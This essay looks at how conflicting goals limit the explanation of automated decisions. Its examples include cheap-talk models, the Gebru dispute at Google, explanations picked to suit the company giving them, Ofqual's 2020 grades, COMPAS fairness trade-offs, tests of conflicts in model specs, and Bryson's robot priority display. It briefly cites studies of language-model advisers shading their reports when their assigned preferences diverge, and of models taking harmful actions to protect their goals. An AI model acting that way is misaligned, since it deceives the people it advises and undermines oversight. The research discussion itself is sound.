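Both summaries are accurate and nobody has hidden anything, but neither the scheduler nor the insurer can work out the other's answer. If the scheduler knows only that the vehicle isn't continuing, the scheduler can't tell whether it is braking or steering. If the insurer knows only that the vehicle isn't steering, the insurer can't tell whether it is braking or continuing. Simas proves the general rule that a summary preserves a decision if and only if it never merges two states that call for different decisions.

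People may not notice what their summary leaves out. Someone who sees only the first sensor can always name the action with the best average score, but if the four states are equally likely, she is wrong a quarter of the time. She may not discover the omission through experience either. If only 00 and 11 have ever occurred, one person can predict the vehicle's action perfectly from the first sensor and another from the second. They agree until 01 comes up. Then one expects the vehicle to brake and the other expects it to continue, but the vehicle steers instead.

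Simas found a similar gap in a small program that recognises handwritten digits from 16 blocks of pixels. An engineer could remove five blocks without changing any prediction on 510 test inputs, but only one if the predictions had to stay the same on all possible inputs. Checking whether a program can safely ignore even one input variable can be coNP-complete, so people often have no quick way to find out what their summaries have lost.

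This supports Bryson's idea that goals shape what people understand, but the difficulty arises because people ask different questions, not because they want opposing things. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer want opposite verdicts, yet they can follow each other's arguments because both look for whatever would change the verdict. The scheduler and the insurer don't oppose each other, and they can solve their problem by pooling their answers, since a vehicle that neither continues nor steers must be braking. With hundreds of sensors and dozens of questions, pooling is still possible, but it takes more time than most people have.

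### Why a biased expert stays vague

When people want different outcomes, an expert may reveal less than she knows. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this with a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who must act on the sender's message. Economists call such messages cheap talk, because they cost nothing to send and the receiver can't check them.

Suppose a bank's engineers know how reliable a new model is, on a scale from 0 to 100, while the head of lending considers every value equally likely. He chooses what percentage of applications the model will handle and wants it to match the model's reliability. The engineers want it to be five points higher. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual percentage and the one it wants. On a scale from 0 to 1, the engineers' bias is b = 1/20.

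The engineers would not keep reporting exact numbers honestly. If the head of lending believed every number, engineers with a model at 40 would report 45. If he learned to subtract five, they would report 50. Sobel and Crawford prove that the engineers can credibly reveal only which of a few ranges contains the true value. At the boundary between two ranges, they must be equally happy with the decisions the two reports would produce, or some of them would switch to the other report. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4*, from an MIT course on game theory, that in this version of the game each range must therefore be longer than the one below it by 4b, or 20 points here.

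If the lowest range has length L, three ranges have a total length of L + (L + 20) + (L + 40) = 100, so L is 13⅓. Four ranges would need more than 120 points, so three is the maximum. The boundaries are at 13⅓ and 46⅔, or 2/15 and 7/15 on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Report | Reliability | Percentage he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 13⅓ | 6⅔ |
| Medium | 13⅓ to 46⅔ | 30 |
| High | 46⅔ to 100 | 73⅓ |

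Engineers whose model is at 40 want the percentage to be 45. Reporting "medium" gets them 30, which is 15 points too low, but "high" would get them 73⅓, which is more than 28 points too high. They therefore honestly report "medium", because they can no longer exaggerate slightly and a large exaggeration would take them further from 45.

A larger bias leaves fewer ranges. Two ranges are possible only if 4b is less than 1, so when b is 1/4 or more (a bias of at least 25 points), the engineers' reports convey no information. This happens even though both sides agree that a model at 95 should handle more applications than one at 5.

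The engineers don't gain from their bias. The head of lending allows for it, so on average they don't get their extra five points, and his decisions miss his own target by about 13 points (root-mean-square error). He would miss by 29 points with no report and by nothing if they could commit to telling the truth, which would also leave them better off. Communication can also break down completely even when the bias is small. If he ignores their reports, they have no reason to make them informative, which gives him reason to keep ignoring them.

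This is a harsh setting because it allows only one message about one number, with no way to check it. Wolitzky also describes a seller who earns the same from either of two products. She can't credibly claim that both are good, but she can credibly say which is better, and in his example this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. In Chung and Harbaugh's experiment with a similar game, people behaved largely as the theory predicts. Those who knew that the expert preferred to sell one of the products partly discounted a recommendation for it.

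Researchers now use the same theory to study AI systems as advisers. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tests language models whose assigned preferences differ from those of the person they advise. Some instructions emphasise honesty and others maximising the payoff. The payoffs stay the same, so any change in a model's reports must come from the wording of the instructions.

### The dispute at Google

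The people involved in the Google dispute gave very different accounts of what happened to Timnit Gebru's paper. Bryson saw the dispute as a possible logical impasse.

Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before their deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He also said the paper left out too much relevant research. For example, it discussed the environmental impact of large language models but not later improvements in their efficiency. In his account, Gebru set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone consulted for the review, and Google accepted her resignation.

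Gebru said she hadn't resigned and that Google had fired her. By her account, managers didn't properly discuss the criticisms before telling her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She offered to take her own name off if Google told her who had objected and agreed on a clearer process for future papers.

Some colleagues disputed Dean's description of the rules. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, said that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive disclosures but never for the quality of the literature review. The staff petition called the episode research censorship. Later that month, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review that year for papers on sensitive topics, and had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light.

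Dean's complaint about missing research could arise because people summarize research for different purposes. Someone who wants to know whether large models are improving will include efficiency gains, while someone who wants to warn about the models' total cost may leave them out. Each could honestly find the other's account unbalanced.

The review itself looks more like cheap talk. Gebru received criticism from unnamed people at a company with a commercial interest in the technology, and she couldn't tell whether their objections were scientific. She therefore had reason to discount even the valid ones. The names she asked for would have helped her check.

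It is also possible that both sides understood each other and Google simply didn't want to publish the paper. The Reuters report makes this more plausible. If so, the dispute was about who had the power to decide, and better communication would not have settled it.

These accounts support Bryson's view that goals conflicted, but they don't show a logical impasse, in which no outcome could satisfy both sides. Gebru had proposed a compromise, and the authors could also have added the missing research. Google may have thought it would have to give up too much under her compromise, but rejecting it was a choice, not a logical necessity. In her slides, Bryson herself treats resolving such conflicts as the work of governance and politics.

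### Explanations from an opponent

Conflicting goals matter just as much when a computer program writes the explanation, because someone chooses the program. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between cooperative and adversarial settings. Engineers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation they can get. A bank that has refused a loan expects the applicant to use the explanation against it, so it would prefer one the applicant can't contest.

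Bordt and colleagues study post-hoc explanations, which a separate program produces after the model has made its decision. Some estimate how much each feature contributed to the decision. Others are counterfactual explanations, which name a change that would have reversed it. Either way, the bank chooses the model, the explanation method and the method's settings. For some methods, it also chooses a reference group to compare the applicant with.

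The bank's original points formula shows how much the reference group can matter. SHAP, a popular method based on game theory, takes the difference between an applicant's score and the group's average score and divides it among the features. For a points formula, a feature's share is its points per unit multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average. The refused applicant earns 35,000 euros, moved eight months ago and has one missed payment. Suppose applicants overall average 40,000 euros in income, 60 months at their address and 0.5 missed payments, while recent movers average 40,000 euros, 10 months and 0.1 missed payments.

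| Feature | Compared with all applicants | Compared with recent movers |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −10 | −10 |
| Time at address | −52 | −2 |
| Missed payment | −20 | −36 |
| Total difference in score | −82 | −48 |

The first column lists her recent move as the main reason for the refusal, and the second lists her missed payment. Both columns are correct. A bank that feared complaints from recent immigrants could use the second and never mention that its formula penalises people who have just arrived.

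Counterfactual explanations give the bank a similar choice. The applicant was 12 points short, so she would also have received the loan with 6,000 euros more income or another year at the same address. If the bank tells her only to wait a year, she has no reason to check her credit file and may never find the false entry. Weller (2017) warns in *Transparency* that when many explanations are faithful, a company can choose one that benefits itself.

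Real models offer even more explanations to choose from. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. When two types of model made the same decision about a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one also worked for the other. On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

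Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner should ignore a company's explanations and test its system directly. A regulator examining a bank, for example, could submit pairs of applications that differ only in nationality and compare the results. She would need the same access to check whether the bank's explanations match its decisions, and once she has it, she doesn't need the explanations. They leave open how much such tests can establish.

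Their argument is stronger for regulators than for applicants, who usually can't test the model. If a bank tells an applicant in writing that it would have lent to her without the missed payment, she can have the entry corrected and apply again. The bank may have chosen that explanation from many possible ones, but she can still act on it and hold the bank to it.

### How often explanation methods disagree

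A bank can exploit its choice of explanation method only if the methods give different results. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how often methods disagree. They interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. They then compared six methods on four datasets.

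One measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the features in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. For a neural network that classified defendants as high or low risk, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for some defendants. The methods agreed even less for a model that sorted news articles by topic. On images, two methods that divided each picture into the same large regions had a correlation of 0.90, while two that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

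In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with these methods and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) objects that most reported disagreements are between methods that calculate different things, so we shouldn't expect their results to agree. Disagreement is informative only if the methods share a baseline and other basic settings. This advice is useful to an engineer, who can choose the method that answers her question. It is less useful to an applicant, because the bank chooses which question to answer and may not tell her that it had a choice.

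Choosing a different model can also change the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) reports 93,510 comparisons between models that gave the same predictions, across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of comparisons, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP explanations was below 0.5. Explanations mostly agreed between models of the same type, but often differed between decision-tree and linear models. In one example, both types rated a defendant as high risk, but one gave most weight to prior convictions and the other to age.

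Two models can reach the same answer in different ways, so their explanations can differ without either being wrong. A defendant needs the explanation of the model that the court used. But a company with several equally accurate models can choose one partly for the explanations it produces, and nobody would see this in its accuracy figures.

*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out that explanation methods can also agree and all be wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets engineers control the amount of agreement when they train a model. This may help a team that wants consistent explanations, but a company could also use it to make its explanations look more reliable than they are. *GRANITE* (2026) is safer for outsiders because it leaves the model unchanged and looks for the kinds of cases in which different methods agree.

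### When disclosure or an intermediary helps

Communication works much better when the receiver can check the evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but can't lie. If the bank's engineers can only show genuine test results or stay silent, those with the best model will show their results. The head of lending will then infer that silence means a worse model, so engineers with the next-best model will show theirs too, and so on down to the worst. In laboratory experiments that Frechette (2017) presented, senders gave more information when it was verifiable, and receivers relied on it more.

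This reasoning fails if the receiver doesn't know that the evidence exists or doesn't treat silence as suspicious. An applicant is unlikely to wonder why the bank hasn't published its tests for bias. Mandatory disclosure is most useful in such cases, if the law specifies what the bank must disclose. The bank has little room to select a flattering answer if it must publish error rates for each group of applicants, on data that a regulator chose, but it keeps all the choices that Bordt and colleagues describe if it only has to provide "an explanation".

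A weaker rule requires people to give reasons. In *Tell Me Why* (2025), a supervisor collects experts' beliefs and passes on an updated view. The experts would rather not write out their reasons, because doing so takes effort. If the supervisor commits to ignoring any report without reasons, and the pay covers the effort, the experts have an incentive to give both their reasons and their true beliefs.

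Disclosing everything about an AI system can cause harm. Weller notes that people can use the details to game the system, and that companies have less incentive to develop systems that others can copy. But a partial explanation may lead an applicant to make changes that don't help her. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by choosing explanations that won't prompt harmful responses.

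A neutral intermediary can help even without checking anything. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes an example by the economist Roger Myerson in which a sender releases a carrier pigeon in only one of two situations, and the pigeon arrives only half the time. If it arrives, the receiver knows which situation he is in, but if it doesn't, he can't tell whether she sent it. So he reacts less strongly to silence, which can make it worthwhile for her to use the pigeon honestly. A mediator who sometimes fails to pass on messages has the same effect.

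In the model with the engineers, this kind of noise lets some information through when the bias is between 25 and 50 points, a range in which direct reports convey nothing. The benefit can be small when direct reports already convey some information. Blume and colleagues give an example with a bias of 10 points in which noise reduces the receiver's expected loss by less than 3%. An intermediary who can inspect the evidence would usually help more, because the engineers' reports could then be checked.

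The head of lending could also stop asking for reports and let the engineers choose the percentage, up to a fixed limit. According to Wolitzky, the best limit at a bias of five points is 95%. The engineers then choose five points more than he would like, except near the top of the scale, and his typical error falls from about 13 points to 5. At a bias of 25 points, where he would learn nothing from their reports, this arrangement still halves his expected loss. He has to know the size of their bias to set the limit, and he must keep to that limit afterwards. If the bias is 50 points or more, his best option is to fix the percentage at 50 and ignore them.

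## How conflicting objectives inside a system obscure its decisions

A single system can also have conflicting aims, and someone has to decide which one takes priority. That decision often becomes a number in a formula, or a setting that engineers discard after training. An exact account of the computation then shows how one aim prevailed, but not why someone chose to give it priority.

Suppose the bank wants to avoid bad loans and also to lend to people who have never had credit. It gives each applicant a safety score and an access score, both from 0 to 100, and lends if 0.7 × safety + 0.3 × access is at least 60. An applicant with 50 for safety and 80 for access gets 35 + 24 = 59, so the bank refuses her. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, she would have scored 30 + 32 = 62 and received the loan. Her refusal therefore depended on somebody's choice of weights, and the engineers can show her every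 step of the calculation without explaining that choice.

Engineers may train a neural network to reduce a weighted total of two kinds of error. The weight they choose shapes the network but isn't recorded in it. An outsider with a full copy of the network would have to infer the weight from its decisions, and many weights fit the same decisions. For example, any safety weight above two-thirds fits this applicant's refusal.

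### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the coronavirus. More than a million pupils had been due to sit exams, including A levels, which largely decide university places. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade in each subject and rank the pupils. It then used a statistical model to adjust the estimates.

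According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the model predicted the spread of grades at each school from the school's past results in the subject, allowing for how well that year's pupils had done in earlier exams. Pupils then received grades in the order of their teachers' ranking. Suppose 30 pupils at a school take maths, and in past years a tenth got an A and nobody got the top grade, A*. If this year's pupils have similar earlier results, the three at the top of the ranking get an A, even if one of them is brilliant. Where a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, the model relied more on the teachers' estimates, because past results are a poor guide to the grades of such small groups.

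Ofqual had good reasons to adjust the estimates. Unadjusted, they would have raised the share of A* grades at A level from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Some schools were also more generous than others, so pupils with strict teachers would have lost out. The model helped to prevent grade inflation and treat schools equally, but it could be unfair to an outstanding pupil at a weak school. In *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* (Brookings), Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, argues that preventing inflation school by school and being fair to individuals were "fundamentally in conflict".

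The model lowered almost 40% of teachers' assessments in England by at least one grade, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. Ofqual's summary instead emphasised that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's estimate. Both figures can be true because most reductions were by a single grade, but a pupil can lose a university place over one grade. After days of protest, the government abandoned the calculated grades. *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) recounts that Ofqual told the exam boards to reissue results using the teachers' grades.

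The government had publicly stated the aim of preventing grade inflation beforehand, although Coyle writes that nobody had. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, told Parliament on 23 March that the distribution of grades would follow a similar pattern to other years. He repeated the aim on 31 March in his instructions to Ofqual, Williamson (2020), *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*, which the Department for Education made public on 3 April in its *Direction issued to the Chief Regulator of Ofqual* (2020). On 15 April, Ofqual (2020) opened a public consultation on the principles it should follow.

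The details of the method took much longer to appear. The Education Committee published *Getting the grades they've earned* (2020) on 11 July, and its MPs called for the model to be published immediately. Four days later, Tes' *Release of GCSE grading details may come after results* (2020) reported that Ofqual would not commit to publishing it before results day. On 21 July, Ofqual released some information about how it was producing the results. The full technical report, which FE News' *Awarding GCSE, AS & A levels in summer 2020* (2020) lists at 319 pages, came out on results day, 13 August.

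The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) gives reasons why the exam regulators held back the details of their method. They had little time, they didn't want to make pupils anxious, and they feared that earlier publication would affect the teachers' estimates. The last reason can't explain the delay after early June, because English schools had submitted their estimates by then. Earlier publication would have let more statisticians examine the method, and someone might have warned what would happen to strong pupils at weak schools.

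But even from the full method, such a pupil could not have learned why her school's history counted for more than her own work. On results day, Williamson wrote to Ofqual that his "over-riding priority" in March had been for pupils to receive grades that reflected their work (Department for Education, *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier 13 August*, 2020). In his instructions of 31 March, he had not specified what to do if this priority conflicted with keeping the usual distribution of grades.

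Ofqual tested several models on earlier years' data and chose the one that predicted pupils' grades most accurately without systematically affecting groups such as ethnic minorities. The test was sensible, but it measured average performance, and exceptional pupils at weak schools are too rare to change an average much. The choice of test therefore sacrificed these pupils' interests, perhaps without anyone deliberately deciding to do so. The pupils couldn't easily challenge that decision, because Williamson had told Ofqual to design appeals around whether the process used the right data and applied the rules correctly. An appeal could correct a mistake in the calculation but couldn't change which aims took priority.

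Ofqual was much more explicit about its priorities for 2021. In December 2020, Stacey (2020) wrote in *Letter from Dame Glenys Stacey to Rt Hon Gavin Williamson CBE MP* that Ofqual would put public confidence "over and above our more well-known objective to secure standards." She added that pupils would need to know less than in 2019 to get the same grade. Anyone who disagreed could object to that priority before it affected any results. The government then cancelled the 2021 exams as well.

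Coyle doubts that governments can always be so open, because political compromises often depend on not saying which aims come first. One minister may want emergency business loans to save jobs while another wants the state to get its money back, and they can still agree on who qualifies. An algorithm that selects the businesses needs a precise objective, so the ministers would have to have the argument they had avoided. That is a real drawback of automation, but in the exam case, leaving the priority unstated only postponed the argument until results day, when it was too late to change the method calmly.

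### Two kinds of fairness in the COMPAS dispute

Some aims are mathematically incompatible, so no system can meet them all, however well engineers design it. COMPAS is a program that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same proportion of those who received it in each group reoffended.

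Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right. She used four quantities, each measured separately for each group:

- p, the base rate, is the proportion of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the proportion of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the proportion of reoffenders whom the program rated low risk.
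- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the proportion of people who don't reoffend whom the program rated high risk.

They always satisfy the equation

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation comes from counting. A share p × (1 − FNR) of the group reoffends after a high-risk rating. For each of these people, (1 − PPV)/PPV others have the same rating but don't reoffend. Multiplying these two quantities and dividing by 1 − p, the share of the group who don't reoffend, gives the false-positive rate.

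Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and the program has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.2 in both.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffend and had a high-risk rating | 400 | 160 |
| Don't reoffend but had a high-risk rating | 100 | 40 |
| Don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

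A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, and the program misses the same proportion of reoffenders in each. Yet people in the first group who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be rated high-risk as their counterparts in the second.

Removing this gap creates another one. If the program also wrongly flagged 20% of the non-reoffenders in the second group, it would flag 160 of them, the same as the number of reoffenders it flagged. A high-risk rating would then be right 80% of the time in the first group but only 50% in the second. The designers could instead lower the first group's false-positive rate to 5% and keep the rating right 80% of the time, but the program would then flag only 100 of that group's 500 reoffenders.

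In the Florida records that ProPublica used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If PPVs and false-negative rates were equal for both groups, this difference alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller proportion of black reoffenders than white reoffenders, which widened the gap. Base rates can be biased too. If police arrest people more readily in one neighbourhood, its residents will appear to reoffend more often, and the equation applies to the recorded figures whether or not they are accurate.

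The choice matters most when a rating leads to a punishment. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives everyone with a high-risk rating a longer sentence. If it is 12 months longer, people in the first group of the example who would not have reoffended serve 12 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 1.8 months more on average than such people in the second. A defendant could receive a perfect explanation of how COMPAS reached his score and still not learn why an equally reliable rating took priority over equal false-positive rates. Chouldechova points out that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, so the equation can't determine which should come first.

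### Written rules that collide

Developers of large language models try to settle conflicts between aims in advance. Some publish documents, called model specifications or constitutions, that describe how their models should behave. Because these developers also use the documents in training, a gap or contradiction in one may lead the model to acquire a priority that nobody chose.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such problems using requests in which two values conflict. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests for each pair. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. After filtering, they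 had more than 300,000 scenarios.

Twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured or opposed each value. In more than 220,000 scenarios, or over 70%, at least two models differed significantly. In more than 70,000, the answers diverged substantially across most of the models.

Models from different companies may disagree because the companies want different behavior, so their disagreement doesn't show that any specification is faulty. Zhang and colleagues therefore also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own document, the Model Spec, using three language models as judges. In 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, the judges found fault with all five answers by majority vote. The share rose to 5.1% in scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Some of these cases involved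 contradictory principles. For example, a model may have to assume that a user has good intentions and also withhold information that could be dangerous.

Even in the strong-disagreement group, at least one answer passed about 95% of the time, so most disagreements don't show that the rules are impossible to follow. The judges also often disagreed with each other, scoring 0.42 on a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, they disagreed about whether a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution was factually accurate.

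Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* that models' behaviour is an unreliable guide to faults in a specification. Models may disagree because of differences in their training or ability, and a contradiction goes unnoticed if they all resolve it the same way. Xie and colleagues examined the text of the August 2026 Model Spec directly, dividing it into 405 rules and asking Claude Opus 5 to find pairs that no single answer could satisfy. For each pair, the model had to describe a concrete situation where the rules conflicted and explain why the rest of the document didn't resolve the conflict. It reported 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five.

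In one confirmed case, a developer asks a model only to translate "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" for use in another program. One rule requires the model to translate without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises. In another case, a user wants a fictional monologue arguing that slavery should be legal. The model should clearly condemn violations of human rights but also help with creative work without imposing a point of view.

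The Model Spec assigns each section to one of five levels of authority, and rules at a higher level override those below. Xie and colleagues searched only for conflicts within a level, which this ranking can't resolve. Their five cases show that a ranking of levels can leave real conflicts unresolved, but they don't show how well the ranking works between levels. OpenAI's developers responded positively and began discussing the cases internally.

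### Bryson's robot and its list of priorities

Bryson's engineering answer is to make the order of priorities a separate part of the system that people can inspect. In Behaviour Oriented Design, a method that dates from her doctoral work in the 1990s, modules handle sensing, action and memory, while a separate plan holds the priorities (Bryson, *The Limits of Artificial Agency*). In *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bryson (2020) objects to building intended values into machines and expecting them to act morally without supervision. She wants machines to carry out their operators' intentions openly, so that others can hold the operators to account.

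Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested whether displaying such a plan helps people understand a robot. Their small tracked robot searched an enclosed area for people. It had six drives, or possible goals: sleeping to save its battery, protecting its motors, scanning ahead while moving, detecting a human, avoiding an obstacle, and roaming. Each drive had a priority and a condition that activated it. If an obstacle came too close while the robot was roaming, the higher-priority avoidance drive took over, and the robot backed away and turned. A screen could highlight the active drives as this happened, so observers could see which goal had interrupted which.

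In the first experiment, 45 people watched a video of the robot, and about half also saw the display. In the second, 55 adults watched the robot itself at a science centre, with the display on or off. The researchers asked what the robot was doing and why, and a marker who didn't know who had seen the display scored the answers from 0 to 6 for accuracy.

| | Without the display | With the display |
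|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, video | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Accuracy, science centre | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's aim, video | 68% | 74% |
| Said they understood the robot's aim, science centre | 50% | 89% |

Both improvements in accuracy were statistically significant, even though nobody had explained the display to the viewers. Many people still misunderstood the robot. One participant with a science or engineering background thought it might be mapping the area before throwing something into a bucket. In the video experiment, people who saw the display were more likely to say the robot was thinking, but they didn't rate it as more intelligent.

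The experiments are weaker evidence about how well people understood the robot's priorities than about how well they understood the robot in general. The questions covered the robot's task, its flashing lights, its pauses and what the person near it was doing, but nobody had to predict which drive would take priority when drives conflicted. The display also named the drives, so a viewer who read "Detect Human" could work out the robot's purpose without understanding the order of priorities.

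Later studies mostly support the general finding. Wortham's doctoral thesis, *Using other minds*, found that a visual or spoken account of a robot's processing helped untrained observers in a larger international sample. Bryson's slides describe a 2024 pilot study in which people who saw a humanoid robot's plan understood the robot better and considered it more under human control. In *Improving HRI through robot architecture transparency* (2021), people who knew how a robot's control system worked interacted with the robot more successfully. A tutorial improved their overall knowledge of the system but not their interaction with the robot.

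### When the priorities are learned

The robot's display works because it shows the plan that controls the robot. A large language model has no such list of priorities controlling it. Its developers can publish the priorities they intended, but training only pushes the model towards them. As Xie and colleagues note, OpenAI acknowledges that its models' behaviour may diverge from the Model Spec. Someone who uses the document to understand a model's decision may therefore be relying on priorities the model didn't follow.

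Researchers can instead try to read a model's learned priorities from its internal activity. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026) gave each value, such as honesty or helpfulness, its own pattern of activity and compared the two patterns when values conflicted. Across five models, the method could distinguish which value would prevail with an average accuracy score of 0.69 to 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It worked even for pairs of values it had not been trained on, but less well when both values were protective. Pushing one model's activity along these patterns also shifted its choices in the intended direction for all eight pairs tested, which suggests that the patterns influence behaviour. These scores are better than guessing, but a robot display with similar accuracy would often highlight the wrong drive.

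A model's values may not have one stable order. *Generative value conflicts reveal LLM priorities*, a 2026 study by Andy Liu and colleagues, found that models' priorities shift when a test moves from multiple-choice questions to open-ended answers, according to *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026). An inspector who ranks a model's values with a questionnaire could therefore get the wrong order for the conversations people have with it. Liu and colleagues also found that giving models a detailed ranking of values can improve their alignment, so a written ranking can help even if the model doesn't follow it perfectly.

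Some systems can also show people a plan before carrying it out. In *SHRIMP* (2026), people gave a robot instructions for household tasks such as setting a table. They rated the system as more transparent when they could see and edit its list of steps than when they saw no plan. These ratings don't establish whether people understood the system, and a list of steps doesn't show why the robot put one aim before another.

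Engineers can keep some priorities outside the trained model. The bank could use ordinary code to check first for errors in an applicant's credit file, then for legal limits on lending, and only then consult its neural network. A log would show which rule decided each case, and this modular design can also help contain parts that nobody understands. But the log reveals only the conflicts that the engineers placed between modules. If they trained the network to balance safety against access, the weight of 0.7 is still hidden inside it, and the applicant can learn why the engineers chose that weight only if they wrote down the reason.

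## Whether complex components are a special obstacle

A neural network surrounded by ordinary code is still a component that nobody fully understands. Bryson doesn't think this stops a bank from answering for its lending system, because banks have always depended on something at least as hard to understand: their staff. Her argument, which she has made in several talks and papers, has four steps:

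- Organisations consist of people, and a human brain is more complex than any AI model.
- Auditors hold organisations to account without studying anyone's brain.
- They look for records and witnesses that show whether people followed proper procedures, and software can keep much more detailed records than people can.
- An organisation can therefore answer for a system that contains a part nobody understands.

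Bryson writes in *Artificial Intelligence and a Politically Sustainable Economy* that "we audit accounts, not accountant's synapses." Her 2020 chapter on AI and the law adds that governments can regulate cyclists without completely understanding the physics of torque. She also notes that testers can treat even the most obscure system as a black box, varying its inputs and recording how its outputs change.

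The argument would hold even if a future model were more complex than a brain, because it rests only on the weaker claim that people are already too complex for an auditor to understand, which few would dispute. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at whoever put the system into use. They must have decided that it was good enough for the job, and others can ask for their reasons. If the technology was inadequate, Kroll would call using it malpractice rather than blame the machine for being inscrutable.

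Financial audits can fail badly, though. In June 2020, the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion on its books probably didn't exist, although the accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for years. EY didn't need to study the accountants' synapses to catch this, but it did need evidence that Wirecard's managers couldn't fake, such as a statement directly from the bank that supposedly held the money. An audit of an AI system likewise depends on records that the system can't falsify.

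### A translator made of checkable steps

Bryson argues that designers can get acceptable results from a component they can't inspect, and uses machine translation as an example. The Turkish pronoun "o" can mean he, she or it, but translation programs that learned from human writing have tended to turn "o bir doktor" into "he is a doctor" and "o bir hemşire" into "she is a nurse". Bryson credits Aylin Caliskan with first exposing translations of this kind. In Bryson's example, the learned model reproduces the stereotypes in its training text, and a simple, transparent algorithm then converts its output into a form the designers have defined in advance as fair. Bryson counts the whole chain as the translator, and wants every stage to be auditable, replicable and demonstrably able to meet its criteria.

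One such chain could work like this:

| Stage | What it does with "o bir doktor" | Criterion it must meet |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | Notes that no word gives the person's gender | Flags every genderless sentence on a test list |
| Learned model | Produces "He is a doctor" | Scores well enough with human translators |
| Simple rule | Adds "She is a doctor" | The two versions differ only in gendered words |

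Google Translate adopted a similar design. Its 2018 version for Turkish produced a masculine and a feminine translation separately, then checked that they differed only in gender. They often differed in other ways too, so the program failed to show both versions for up to 40% of eligible sentences. Melvin Johnson of Google described the replacement in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (2020). The new system translates the sentence once, has a second learned model rewrite the gender, and applies the same check. By Google's measure, it reduced unwarranted gender choices by 95%, compared with 60% for the old system.

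Nobody had to understand either network to establish those figures. But the final check covers only gendered words. If the model translated "doktor" as "lawyer", both versions would be wrong and the check would pass them. A check can protect only properties that designers can state and a program can test. The bank can use a simple rule to stop its network from lending more than the law allows, but no rule can test whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

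The strength of such a chain also depends on how its parts fail. Suppose a network makes a dangerous mistake in 2% of cases, and a check misses 5% of dangerous mistakes. A dangerous mistake then gets past the check in only 0.1% of cases. This holds only if the check catches the network's real mistakes as reliably as it caught the mistakes in testing.

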